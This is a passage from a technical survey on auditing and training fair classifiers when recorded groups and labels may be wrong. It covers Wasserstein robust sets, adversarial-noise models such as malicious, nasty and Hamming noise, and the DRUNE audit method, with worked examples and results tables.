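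Taskesen and colleagues work with equal opportunity, but the same program covers false positive rates if the scores go to accepted negatives. The worst-case equalized-odds gap is then the largest of the four answers. With 5% of labels in doubt, either the true-positive-rate gap or the false-positive-rate gap could be zero, but not both at once. Finding the lowest equalized-odds gap, 0.075, therefore requires a single program that limits both differences together.

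### The greedy solution under full trust

If the auditor fully trusts the groups and labels, only features can change. The gap then widens in group 1's favour when rejected positives in group 1 move across the decision boundary to acceptance, or accepted positives in group 0 move to rejection. These moves don't change the cell sizes, so no other moves are needed to offset them.

Each move uses an amount of the budget equal to the person's distance from the boundary and brings a reward, which is larger in a group with fewer positives. The auditor ranks the candidates by reward per unit of distance and moves them in that order until the budget runs out. For the last person, only a fraction of the record's probability may cross the boundary. This is the standard solution to a knapsack problem with divisible items, and it takes little more time than sorting the records.

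The running example has 450 candidates, 100 in group 1 and 350 in group 0. Suppose 40 of them are 0.1 from the boundary and the rest are 0.2 away. A radius of 0.005 gives a total budget of 10. Moving the nearest 40 uses 4, and the remaining 6 is enough to move another 30. Each move adds 0.002 to the gap, so the 70 moves raise it from 0.10 to 0.24.

With a radius of 0.025, which covers 5% of wrong groups when a group change counts as a distance of 0.5, the same method moves 270 people and the gap reaches 0.64. That is more than twice the 0.30 that group errors alone could produce. An auditor who doubts only the groups and labels should therefore keep the features fixed, because otherwise most of the bound may come from changes in features that the auditor does not doubt.

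The distances are easy to compute for a linear classifier. For a neural network, the auditor may need a heuristic search for the nearest point with a different decision. If the search misses that point, the auditor will overestimate the distance and underestimate the worst-case gap. Ehyaei and colleagues later developed an audit that also assumes full trust.

### Training a logistic classifier against the set

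Taskesen and colleagues also trained classifiers against the worst distribution. Their starting point is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's features into a predicted probability of a positive label. Training minimises

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\Big\{\text{average loss under }Q+\eta\times\text{unfairness under }Q\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ sets the importance of fairness relative to accuracy.

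The true-positive-rate gap would make this problem very hard to solve, because it jumps whenever a person crosses the decision boundary. The researchers replaced it with the difference between the groups' average log predicted probabilities, taken over people with positive labels. If $\eta$ is at most the population share of the smaller of the two positive cells, the problem is convex, so a solver can reliably find the best solution.

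The substitute can miss a large gap. Suppose every positive in one group has a predicted probability of 0.6, while half the positives in the other group have 0.9 and half have 0.4. The two groups have equal average log probabilities, since $0.9\times0.4=0.6^2$, but with a cut-off of 0.5 their true positive rates are 1 and 0.5.

The researchers tested the method on four data sets, training each classifier on 150 people with $\kappa_A=\kappa_Y=0.5$. The tasks were to predict heroin use, high income, reoffending as recorded in COMPAS data, and irregular heartbeat. The table compares ordinary logistic regression, a version with only the fairness penalty, and the robust version. "Gap" means the true-positive-rate gap on test data.

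| Data | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: gap | Fair: accuracy | Fair: gap | Robust: accuracy | Robust: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Adult | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

On the drug use data, the robust version reduced the average gap without reducing accuracy, although the gaps varied a lot between training samples. On Adult, it did no better than the fairness penalty alone. The large improvement on COMPAS came with an accuracy of 0.58, not far above chance. An earlier, non-robust fair classifier reached a gap of 0.12 at the same accuracy.

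The COMPAS result also depends on how the researchers chose the radius. They tried 50 values, discarded those that lost too much accuracy on validation data, and kept the one with the least unfairness by the log measure. They set a much looser accuracy threshold for COMPAS (73%) than for the other data sets (95% to 97%), which they attributed to most of its features being categories rather than numbers. In a second set of runs with a different tuning procedure and a threshold of 70%, the robust classifier had a gap of 0.15 and an accuracy of 0.60.

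Training allowed for wrong groups and labels by setting finite penalties for changing them, but the researchers added no such errors to the data. They also measured every fairness gap using the recorded groups and labels. The improvements therefore show that the method helps a classifier trained on a small sample stay fair on new people from the same source, but not whether it protects against misrecorded groups or labels.

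### A limit for each record and a cap on flips

An average budget lets a few records change a lot if most stay the same. *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto, 2021) uses the same kind of cost but applies the limit $\rho$ to each record separately and keeps the cell sizes fixed.

If the limit $\rho$ applies to each record separately, a record can change group exactly when $\kappa_A$ is at most $\rho$. The paper codes labels as 1 and −1, so a label change uses $2\kappa_Y$ of the limit. Suppose $\rho=1$, $\kappa_A=0.6$ and $\kappa_Y=0.25$. A group change uses 0.6 and leaves 0.4 for moving the features, while a label change uses 0.5 and leaves 0.5. No record can change both, because that would take 1.1.

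If the set allows one record to change, it allows all the others to change too. In the running example with fixed features, unrestricted group changes would allow a true-positive-rate gap of 0.50. Unrestricted label changes would allow a gap of 1, because every positive in group 1 could be someone the classifier accepted and every positive in group 0 could be someone it rejected.

Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto therefore add a cap $\gamma$, the largest share of records whose group or label can change. With $\gamma=0$ no group or label can change, and with $\gamma=1$ the cap has no effect. A record counts once even if both its group and its label change, so $\gamma$ limits group and label changes together.

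In the running example, a 5% cap gives a worst-case gap of 0.30, which occurs when the whole budget is used to change groups. An auditor who expects 5% wrong groups and 5% wrong labels, possibly on different people, needs a cap of 10%. That cap allows 200 people's groups to change, twice as many as the auditor expects, so the single budget is more conservative, with a worst-case gap of 0.50 compared with 0.40 for separate budgets.

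### Two training programs

The researchers train linear classifiers in two ways. The more exact method limits the true-positive-rate gap itself. If the groups and labels are fully trusted, the worst case counts group 1's positives as accepted if moving them a distance of $\rho$ could get them accepted, and group 0's positives as accepted only if they would still be accepted after any such move. The calculation is then repeated with the groups reversed. If 30 rejected positives in group 1 and 20 accepted positives in group 0 lie within $\rho$ of the boundary in the running example, the worst-case rates are 430/500 and 330/500, a gap of 0.20.

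The solver chooses the classifier's weights together with yes-or-no variables that record which people could cross the boundary, which makes the problem a mixed-binary program. When groups and labels can also change, the program needs up to eight of these variables for each training record. Any classifier that meets the limit has a true-positive-rate gap within the chosen tolerance under every distribution in the set.

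The second method replaces the yes-or-no variables with hinge loss, a penalty that grows steadily as a person's score approaches the boundary and crosses to the wrong side. This gives a conic program, a type of convex problem that solvers handle quickly. With full trust and 1,000 COMPAS records, the mixed-binary program took 1,174 seconds and the hinge version took 0.17 seconds.

The faster method does not keep the guarantee. Its hinge measure of unfairness is an upper bound on the true-positive-rate gap, but the measure is never below 1 and the gap can never exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit the gap. When the measure equals 1, the two groups' positives have the same average score but can still have different acceptance rates, just as a gap could remain in the logistic model when the average logs were equal.

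### Experiments with and without robustness

The 2021 paper derives both programs for uncertain groups and labels but tests neither. All its experiments assume full trust, so they give no evidence about finite values of $\kappa_A$ and $\kappa_Y$ or about the cap $\gamma$. They do show how much it helps to add protection against changes in the features to an ordinary fairness constraint.

The researchers trained each classifier on 300 people from the same four data sets and averaged the results over 100 samples. The last two columns give results for the logistic classifier of Taskesen and colleagues, which the researchers also trained with full trust.

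| Data | No constraint: accuracy | No constraint: gap | Hinge, not robust: accuracy | Hinge, not robust: gap | Hinge, robust: accuracy | Hinge, robust: gap | Logistic, robust: accuracy | Logistic, robust: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Drug use | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
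| Arrhythmia | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

On three of the four data sets, most of the reduction in the gap came from the fairness constraint. Adding robustness roughly halved the remaining gap on COMPAS and Arrhythmia and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but it made no difference on Adult. On the drug use data, robustness accounted for most of the reduction, and the logistic classifier had the smallest gap.

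The later journal version covers five real data sets and describes the loss of accuracy as negligible. The 2021 figures support that description for three data sets. On COMPAS, the unconstrained classifier was 14 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss, and the robust hinge classifier lost 8 of those points.

### When the recorded cell sizes are wrong

Both papers assume that the recorded number of people in each cell is correct, even if some of the people are in the wrong cell, so the errors must offset each other. If the groups are correct, for example, then for each person wrongly given a negative label, someone else in the same group must have been wrongly given a positive one.

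Many real errors are one-sided. In the main analysis of hidden reoffenders, for example, every wrong label was a missed arrest. The true number of reoffenders is therefore higher than the recorded number, and the true distribution lies outside the Wasserstein set however large its radius.

Random errors can also break the assumption, because equal error rates misclassify more people from the larger group. In an earlier example, a 5% error rate in each true group raised the smaller group's recorded share from 10% to 14%.

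The next table shows how much the assumption affects the largest true-positive-rate gap in the running example. The features are fixed, and up to 5% of records can have each kind of error.

| Possible errors | Cell sizes fixed | Cell sizes free |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Labels | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Groups and labels, separate budgets | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The label figure reaches 0.30 if all 100 rejected positives in group 1 should have had negative labels, which makes group 1's true positive rate 400/400. (The bound of 0.25 in the discussion of hidden reoffenders also let the cell sizes vary, but it limited each group to 50 errors.) If those 100 people's labels are correct but they belong to group 0, the rates are 400/400 and 350/600, and the gap is 0.42. If 100 rejected people in group 0 with negative labels should also have had positive ones, group 0's rate falls to 350/700 and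 the gap rises to 0.50.

Under-reporting alone can also push the gap above the bound. If 100 rejected people in group 0 are wrongly labeled negative, the group's true positive rate is 350/600, or 0.58. The true gap is then 0.22, slightly above the supposed maximum of 0.20 for a 5% label error rate.

Fixing the cell sizes also distorts the lower end of the range, because it implies that label errors alone can never bring the equalized-odds gap below 0.075. But suppose 65 people in group 1 who are labeled negative should be positive, 65 people in group 0 who are labeled positive should be negative, and 24 of the 65 in each group were accepted. After correcting these labels, both groups have a true positive rate of about 0.75 and a false positive rate of about 0.175. Errors in 6.5% of the labels could therefore account for the whole gap.

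Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto acknowledge that their guarantee for new data fails unless the true cell shares match the recorded ones. An appendix relaxes this assumption by letting the shares vary within a set limit, but it keeps every person's group and label as recorded and moves only the features. It therefore allows for a sample that happens to contain too many people from one cell, but not for people recorded in the wrong cell. A separate model in the paper lets people change cells, but no model allows both this and varying shares.

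An auditor can combine the two with a small change to the linear program, which does not require the final cell shares to equal the recorded ones. If outside evidence suggests that 30% of group 0 reoffended when the records show 25%, the auditor can set the final share to 30% and search for the worst distribution with that share. If the evidence gives only a range, the auditor can solve the program for many values in that range and report the largest gap. The radius must be large enough to allow the move from the recorded shares to each new set of shares.

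### Setting the prices and the radius

Both papers choose the radius by cross-validation, training with several values and comparing the results on records held out from training. Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto try 40 values and keep the one with the highest accuracy minus half the true-positive-rate gap. Cross-validation is a reasonable way to protect against a small sample, but it can't reveal how many recorded groups or labels are wrong, because the held-out records contain the same kinds of errors as the training records.

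Estimating recording errors requires a sample in which someone has checked the true group and label. Suppose the share of records with a wrong group is $e_A$ and the share with a wrong label is $e_Y$. If features are correct and labels are coded 0 and 1, a set with an average budget covers these errors when

$$\rho\ \ge\ \kappa_A e_A+\kappa_Y e_Y.$$

Many combinations of the radius and the weights on group changes ($\kappa_A$) and label changes ($\kappa_Y$) satisfy this condition, and some give much tighter bounds than others. With 5% errors in each column and both weights at 0.5, the radius has to be 0.05. That radius also allows the groups of 10% of people to change, so the worst-case gap is 0.50. If $\kappa_A$ is 1 and $\kappa_Y$ is 0.5, the radius has to be 0.075, but the worst-case gap falls to 0.40, the same as with separate limits on group and label errors.

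The second set of transport costs works better because a group change widens the gap twice as much as a label change and now costs twice as much, so using the label budget for group changes does not increase the worst-case gap. In this example the best ratio of group cost to label cost is two to one whatever the error rates are, as long as enough people remain for each exchange, so the rarer error does not need a higher cost. With other cell sizes the best ratio may differ. It is simpler to give the linear program two separate budgets, which adds one variable to the dual.

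The error rate estimated from the checked sample is also uncertain. If 10 of 200 checked records have the wrong group, the estimate is 5%, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 2% to 8%. A cautious auditor would use 8%, which raises the worst-case gap for group errors from 0.30 to 0.42.

The auditor can use the same sample to test the assumption about cell sizes. Suppose 10 of the checked people in one group have wrong labels, and all 10 labels are negative but should be positive. If errors in the two directions were equally common, all 10 would go the same way in only about 1 in 500 such samples, so the auditor should correct the cell shares before calculating any bounds.

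For the appendix model, which allows for sampling error only, Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto prove how fast the radius can shrink as data accumulate. The rate is slow when there are many features. With ten features, increasing the number of people in a cell from 100 to 10,000 reduces the radius by only about a third. The formula also contains constants that depend on the unknown true distribution, so the researchers use cross-validation in practice.

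When nobody can check the records, an auditor can instead ask how many errors they would have to contain for the classifier to be fair. Taskesen and colleagues propose a test based on the smallest radius at which the Wasserstein set contains a distribution with no true-positive-rate gap. A large radius is evidence that the classifier is unfair, but they leave the cut-off for "large" to future research.

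With features and cell sizes fixed, the running example would satisfy equal opportunity if the recorded group were wrong for 2.5% of people, or the label for 5%, in the most favourable pattern. For equalized odds, the group would have to be wrong for at least 3.75% of people, because the false positive rates must also match. An auditor can calculate these thresholds without estimating the actual error rates, then compare them with what is known about similar records. For example, the hospital records that disagreed with about a quarter of families had an error rate several times higher than either group threshold.

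## How much an adversary can do with a few corrupted records

A Wasserstein set with a flip budget allows errors to fall in the worst possible places, but it doesn't assume that anyone puts them there on purpose. Research on adversarial noise assumes an adversary who knows the training data, the distribution behind them and the learning method, and who alters a small share of the records to make the classifier as inaccurate or unfair as possible. Any guarantee against this adversary also covers clerical mistakes and bad guesses that corrupt the same share of records in the same ways.

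### Which records change, and how much of each

Under malicious noise, each record is open to tampering with probability $\alpha$, and the adversary can replace the features, group and label of those records with anything. Nasty noise is a stronger model in which the adversary also chooses which records to replace. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) study what they call the Hamming model, in which the adversary chooses the records but can change only the recorded group.

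Suppose an adversary can alter 1% of 10,000 records, half of each group has positive labels, and a classifier's true positive rate is 0.80 in every group. The table shows how low or high the adversary could make one group's recorded rate.

| Group's share of records | Malicious noise | Hamming model | Nasty noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 to 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
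| 2% | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

A group with 2% of the records has 200 members here, 100 of them with positive labels. An adversary who chooses which 100 records to corrupt can replace all of the group's positives. Under malicious noise, only about 2 of the 100 corruptible records belong to the group, but the adversary can turn all 100 into false members with positive labels. About half of the group's recorded positives are then fake.

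Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give the general limit. If a share $r$ of all records are positives in the group, malicious noise can shift the group's true positive rate by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, this is 0.04 for the largest group in the table and 0.50 for the smallest.

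### A training program that tolerates altered groups

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi measure fairness by dividing the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 is perfect. In the running example, the ratio is 0.875 for true positive rates and 0.75 for false positive rates. An ordinary fair-training program minimises error while keeping the recorded ratio above a target $\tau$. Their version changes the target and adds a second constraint. Leaving out the allowance for sampling error, it is

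$$\min_f\ \text{recorded error}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{recorded ratio}(f)\ge\tau\left(\frac{1-\alpha/\lambda}{1+\alpha/\lambda}\right)^2,\qquad s_a(f)\ge\lambda-\alpha\ \text{ for every group } a.$$

For true positive rates, $s_a(f)$ is the share of all records that are positives in recorded group $a$ and accepted by the classifier $f$. The developer supplies $\lambda$, a lower bound on this share in every true group under the best fair classifier.

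The first constraint is looser than the original target because tampering can make the best fair classifier look less fair, so the original target could exclude it. The second constraint excludes classifiers that accept so few people in some group that altering a few records could greatly change the group's rate.

If $\alpha$ is below $\lambda/2$ and there are enough data, the program's solution has an error at most about $2\alpha$ above that of the best fair classifier. The gap can reach $2\alpha$ because altering a share $\alpha$ of the records can lower the chosen classifier's measured error by up to $\alpha$ and raise the best fair classifier's by up to $\alpha$. If the classifiers don't use the group as an input, changing the recorded groups doesn't affect their measured errors, so the $2\alpha$ term disappears.

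The true ratio is at least about

$$\tau-\frac{8\alpha\tau}{\lambda-2\alpha}.$$

This is above zero only if $\alpha$ is less than a tenth of $\lambda$. Suppose the best fair classifier accepts as many people as the classifier in the running example. The smaller number of accepted positives is 350 out of 2,000 records, so $\lambda=0.175$ for true positive rates. The smaller number of accepted negatives is 75, so $\lambda=0.0375$ for false positive rates. With a target of 0.8, the guarantees are:

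| Share of records altered | True-positive-rate ratio | False-positive-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | At least 0.76 | At least 0.62 |
| 1% | At least 0.39 | No guarantee |
| 5% | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The program can impose both ratios at once, as equalized odds requires. But a good classifier makes few false positives, so $\lambda$ is small and the guarantee for false positive rates is weak. The bounds for X-ray classifiers had the same problem. Small groups also make $\lambda$ small. In the 2% group above, accepted positives are 0.8% of all records, so the guarantee for true positive rates disappears once the adversary can alter 8 records in 10,000.

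Part of this weakness is unavoidable. For acceptance rates, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that a positive $\lambda$ is necessary for any reasonably flexible class of classifiers, such as decision trees. Without it, and with a target ratio of 0.8, no method can guarantee both a true ratio above 0.5 and an extra error below one half, however small $\alpha$ is. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall in the ratio much smaller than $\alpha/(20\lambda)$ without risking a large loss of accuracy. Their own bound on the shortfall is roughly $8\alpha/\lambda$, 160 times as large, so the program may do much better than the table suggests.

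An appendix to the longer version of *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* extends the same guarantees to nasty noise. The proof requires only a limit on how many records differ from the originals, regardless of how they differ.

### Tests against two adversaries

The researchers tested the program against two simulated adversaries. Both first find the best fair classifier, then take people it rejects in one group and record them in the other, which makes the first group's acceptance rate look higher. One adversary moves people who were rejected correctly, and the other moves people who were rejected wrongly.

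The first test used 1,000 artificial records on which an unconstrained classifier was almost perfectly accurate and already met the target ratio of 0.8. With 5% of the group labels altered, the matrix method for known random flip rates kept a ratio of about 0.80, but its accuracy fell to 0.80. The new program and the unconstrained classifier both kept their accuracy and ratio, so the test shows the harm of assuming the wrong kind of noise more than any benefit from the new program.

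The second test used COMPAS, with sex as the group and 3.5% of entries altered. The researchers measured the results on unaltered test data.

| Method | Correct rejections moved: ratio | Correct rejections moved: accuracy | Wrong rejections moved: ratio | Wrong rejections moved: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
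| Error-tolerant program | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The program reached the highest ratio against the first adversary. Against the second, Lamy's method reached a ratio of 0.97 with an accuracy of 0.57. The fairness gains came with a large loss of accuracy. A constant prediction is right for slightly more than half of the people in COMPAS, and the program lost about half of the unconstrained classifier's advantage over that baseline.

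These ratios compare acceptance rates, which puts equalized-odds post-processing at a disadvantage. The researchers also gave the program the exact share of altered records and solved it with a heuristic, which may miss the optimal solution that the theorem describes. They note that the program's success depends on a suitable $\lambda$. Setting it too low loosens both constraints and can reduce fairness, while setting it too high can rule out the best fair classifier and reduce accuracy.

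### Two worlds with the same records

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study how malicious noise can affect any learner that must choose from a fixed list of classifiers. For demographic parity, their proof uses two possible populations that differ only in two rare types of people. In the first population, one type consists of qualified members of the small group, and the other consists of unqualified members of the large group. In the second, these descriptions are swapped. The list contains two classifiers, one perfectly accurate for each population.

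The adversary adds contradictory records of both types until the data look the same under either possible true distribution. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two, so the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it rejects the small group's qualified members and accepts the large group's unqualified ones.

For equal opportunity, let $P$ be the share of all records that are positives in the group with fewer of them. If $\alpha$ is small compared with $P$ and with the share of negatives, there are cases in which the adversary has at least an even chance of causing

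$$\text{extra error}\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\qquad \text{extra gap}\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)P}.$$

The same bounds hold until $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ reaches $2P$, provided negatives are common enough. With 1% corruption, the extra gap is 0.02 if $P$ is 25%, but 0.51 if $P$ is 1%. Cutting both $\alpha$ and $P$ to 0.1% still leaves an extra gap of 0.50, so the extra unfairness need not vanish as $\alpha$ approaches zero if $P$ shrinks at the same rate. In these theorems the extra error shrinks with $\alpha$ while the extra unfairness can stay large, although Blum and colleagues summarise the result as a constant loss of accuracy.

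In another construction, the adversary makes the learner return a classifier that is as accurate as any on the list but has a needlessly large gap. Konstantinov and Lampert consider this more worrying in practice, because a developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice the problem.

They show that a learner can match these limits, up to constant factors, by minimising the recorded error plus a multiple of the recorded gap, but the constants are large. If $\alpha$ is 1%, $P$ is 25% and the error and gap have equal weight, the lower bound on the extra combined loss is 0.03 and the upper bound is 0.46.

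### What randomized classifiers can save

The construction depends on the list being short. If the list also contained a classifier that accepts everybody, the learner could always get a gap of zero by choosing it, though it would lose accuracy. Blum and colleagues give the learner more useful options, which are randomized versions of every classifier on the list. A randomized version follows the original decision with probability $1-p$ and otherwise accepts with probability $q$, and the learner can choose different values of $p$ and $q$ for each group.

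For demographic parity, this limits the accuracy loss to $2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or about 2% with 1% corruption. An adversary can shift a small group's acceptance rate a lot, but correcting the shift changes few decisions. In a group with 2% of the records, the largest shift is 0.34, and undoing it changes decisions for only 0.7% of the population. Malicious noise reduces accuracy in proportion to $\alpha$ even with no fairness requirement. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that the best achievable error in that case is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ for deterministic classifiers and half that for randomized ones.

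The loss is larger under equal opportunity, of order $\sqrt\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1%, the small group supplies 10% of the records, half of each group is qualified, and a perfect classifier exists. The adversary adds records that look exactly like the small group's unqualified members but have positive labels. These make up about 17% of the group's recorded positives, so the perfect classifier appears to have a true positive rate of 0.83 in the small group and 1 in the large one.

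The learner can make the rates equal by rejecting 17% of the large group's qualified members, which makes 7.6% of all decisions wrong, or by accepting all the small group's unqualified members, which makes 5% wrong. Even the smaller of these errors is five times the corrupted share. With 0.01% corruption and a small group of 1%, the second correction would make 0.5% of all decisions wrong, or fifty times the corrupted share. Blum and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the order $\sqrt\alpha$ in general.

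Under equalized odds, the loss in accuracy may not shrink as the adversary corrupts fewer records. Suppose a small group supplies 1% of the records, and the adversary adds a copy of each member's record with the opposite label. No classifier can then separate the group's positives from its negatives, so the group's true and false positive rates in the corrupted data must be equal. Equalized odds requires the large group to have the same rates, so its two rates must also be equal. If half of the large group has positive labels, a classifier that meets this requirement gets half of its decisions in that group wrong, however well the features predict the label.

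Under equal opportunity, the learner could accept everybody in the small group and classify the large group perfectly, since both true positive rates would be 1. Equalized odds rules this out because the false positive rate would be 1 in the small group and 0 in the large group. Even if both rates may differ by up to 0.05 between groups, the error in the large group is still at least 45%.

Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift*, prove that the accuracy of the best randomized fair classifier is robust to malicious noise under several fairness criteria. These include equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates separately, but not together. Their classifier needs to randomize on at most one data point.

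These results about randomization concern accuracy. Blum and colleagues require the classifier to be fair on the corrupted records, so it may still be unfair to the true groups. In the demographic-parity example, the 2% group's true acceptance rate could differ from its recorded rate by up to 0.34 even after the correction.

### Ordinary errors and deliberate ones

Few recording errors are made by someone who knows the learning algorithm. A clerk who guesses a patient's race does not also copy every record in a small group and reverse the diagnosis in the copies. The impossibility results also use specially built distributions, so they show that no method is safe on every distribution, not that a particular data set is at risk. Random errors can be far more common and do much less harm, as with the 40% of genders guessed wrongly in the drug-use survey. The guarantee of Celis, Mehrotra and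 Vishnoi can't cover even a 5% error rate, because $\lambda$ is never above one half when there are two or more groups. They acknowledge that methods built for random noise can do better when the noise is independent and its distribution is known.

But random flips can be too mild a model of real errors. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), for example, simulates corruption by flipping a random 20% of the recorded sexes in Adult's training data, whereas real mistakes tend to cluster. A model that guesses race from addresses makes the same mistake about many people in the same neighbourhood, and hospital records were especially poor for children with more than one racial identity. Some people also misreport on purpose, and anyone can add false records to data collected from the web or through an open survey. Konstantinov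 and Lampert cite experiments in which deliberately poisoned data severely damaged fair learners.

The worst case is most relevant to small groups, where a few clustered mistakes can have nearly the same effect as an attack. Small groups also take the least work to check. Konstantinov and Lampert recommend strict data collection and point to evidence that even a small trusted data set can greatly improve learning from corrupted records. If a group has 200 recorded members among 10,000 people, an auditor could verify all 200 and remove any who don't belong. To find members wrongly recorded in another group, the auditor would still need to sample the remaining 9,800.

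## A 2025 audit method: worst-case gaps against resampled estimates

An audit's result depends on which people are in the data, even if every recorded group and label is correct. Ehyaei and colleagues studied this on eight public data sets, including Adult, CelebA, law-school records and HELOC, which contains applications for home-equity credit. They drew 1,000 people, trained a classifier on them, measured its fairness gaps, and repeated the process 10,000 times. They also trained a single classifier and measured its gaps on 10,000 samples of 1,000 people each, so only the audit sample varied.

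The measured gaps varied widely, and the researchers single out HELOC as one of the unstable data sets. They plot the spread for each data set but don't tabulate it. If auditors repeatedly drew 1,000 people from a large population with the running example's rates, 250 in each combination of group and label, 95% of the samples would give a true-positive-rate gap between about 0.02 and 0.18. Sampling error grows when these combinations contain fewer people. If a group had only 25 people with positive labels and a true positive rate of 0.70, sampling error in that rate alone would be about 0.18 either way.

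Chance also raises the measured equalized-odds gap on average, because the gap is the larger of two absolute differences. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.175 in both groups has a true gap of zero, but its measured gap would average about 0.04 in samples of 1,000.

### The largest gap over a Wasserstein ball

Ehyaei and colleagues propose auditing the largest gap over a Wasserstein ball around the recorded data $\hat P$. For equalized odds, a classifier passes at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

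$$\sup_{Q:\ W_q(Q,\hat P)\le\delta}\ \max\{|\mathrm{TPR}_1-\mathrm{TPR}_0|,\ |\mathrm{FPR}_1-\mathrm{FPR}_0|\}\ \le\ \varepsilon,$$

with both differences calculated under $Q$. Groups and labels can't change in this ball, so only features move. The exponent $q$ controls how much long moves cost: if person $i$ moves a distance $d_i$, the average of $d_i^q$ must be at most $\delta^q$. With $q=2$, moving someone twice as far uses four times as much of the budget. With $q=\infty$, everybody can move up to $\delta$ and nobody can move further.

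The choice of $q$ matters a lot. In the earlier example of feature changes, 450 people could widen the true-positive-rate gap by crossing the decision boundary. Forty of them were 0.1 from it and the rest 0.2. A radius of 0.01 now gives these results:

| Exponent | People who cross | Worst-case true-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| $q=1$ | 120 | 0.34 |
| $q=2$ | 20 | 0.14 |
| $q=\infty$ | 0 | 0.10 |

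Small groups are harder to certify. With $q=\infty$, the method can bound the increase in the gap by the share of people within $\delta$ of the boundary, divided by the share in the smaller of the two cells. If 1% of people are that close and the smaller cell holds 2% of the population, the bound on the increase is 0.50.

### The dual form and DRUNE

To find the largest gap in group 1's favour, let $\omega_i$ be the reward for moving person $i$ across the boundary. For a rejected positive in group 1 or an accepted positive in group 0, it equals 1 divided by the cell's share of the data. For everyone else it is zero. If $d_i$ is the person's distance from the boundary, the largest possible increase in the gap is

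$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda\delta^q+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\{0,\ \omega_i-\lambda d_i^q\}\Big\}.$$

The unknown $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of the moving budget used. In the running example with $q=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, each reward is 4 and the best $\lambda$ is 400. At that value, nobody's reward exceeds the penalty for moving, so the sum is zero and the increase is $400\times0.0001=0.04$. Moving the 20 people in the table achieves exactly this increase. Here $\lambda$ is the only unknown, whereas the Wasserstein sets in which groups and labels could change needed a separate adjustment for each cell.

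The algorithm, called DRUNE (Distributionally Robust Unfairness Estimator), gets the same answer by sorting:

1. Find each person's distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary.
2. Choose whom to move with the greedy method that Taskesen and colleagues described for trusted groups and labels, which ranks people by reward per unit of cost. The cost of moving a person is now $d_i^q$, and the total budget is $N\delta^q$.
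3. Add the increase to the measured difference between the groups.

An equalized-odds audit takes four runs, one in each direction for each label, and reports the largest result.

Step 1 takes most of the computation. For a linear classifier, the distance from a person to the boundary has a simple formula. For a curved boundary, DRUNE searches for a point where the classifier's score equals the cut-off and where, under Euclidean distance, the line from the person meets the boundary at a right angle. It starts from a guess and improves it with Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of these two conditions. The computation per person grows with the cube of the number of features.

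Another version calculates distances on a grid covering the feature space. This is faster when there are many people but practical only with very few features. A grid with 50 points per feature has 125,000 points for three features and about $10^{17}$ for ten.

### Choosing the radius from the sample size

The paper's finite-sample theorem requires the radius $\delta$ to exceed $\alpha/\sqrt N$, where $\alpha$ depends on the desired confidence and on how varied the candidate classifiers are. If the sample is also large enough relative to the typical distance from the boundary, then with the chosen probability the sample's worst-case gap is at least as large as the gap in the population it came from. This holds for every candidate classifier at once, so it remains valid for a classifier trained on the same records. A companion result limits the overstatement by bounding the sample's worst-case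 gap above by the population's worst-case gap at radius $\delta+\alpha/\sqrt N$.

The rate is good, since a hundred times as much data allows a radius one-tenth the size, but the constant $\alpha$ is too large for the theorem to give an auditor a usable radius. The appendix's formula for $\alpha$ begins with a factor of 48 and gives at least 240 for any set of candidates that includes two clearly different classifiers. With 1,000 records, the radius would have to exceed 7, which is far enough to move almost anyone across the boundary if the features have a standard deviation of 1. A radius of 0.01 would require more than 500 million records.

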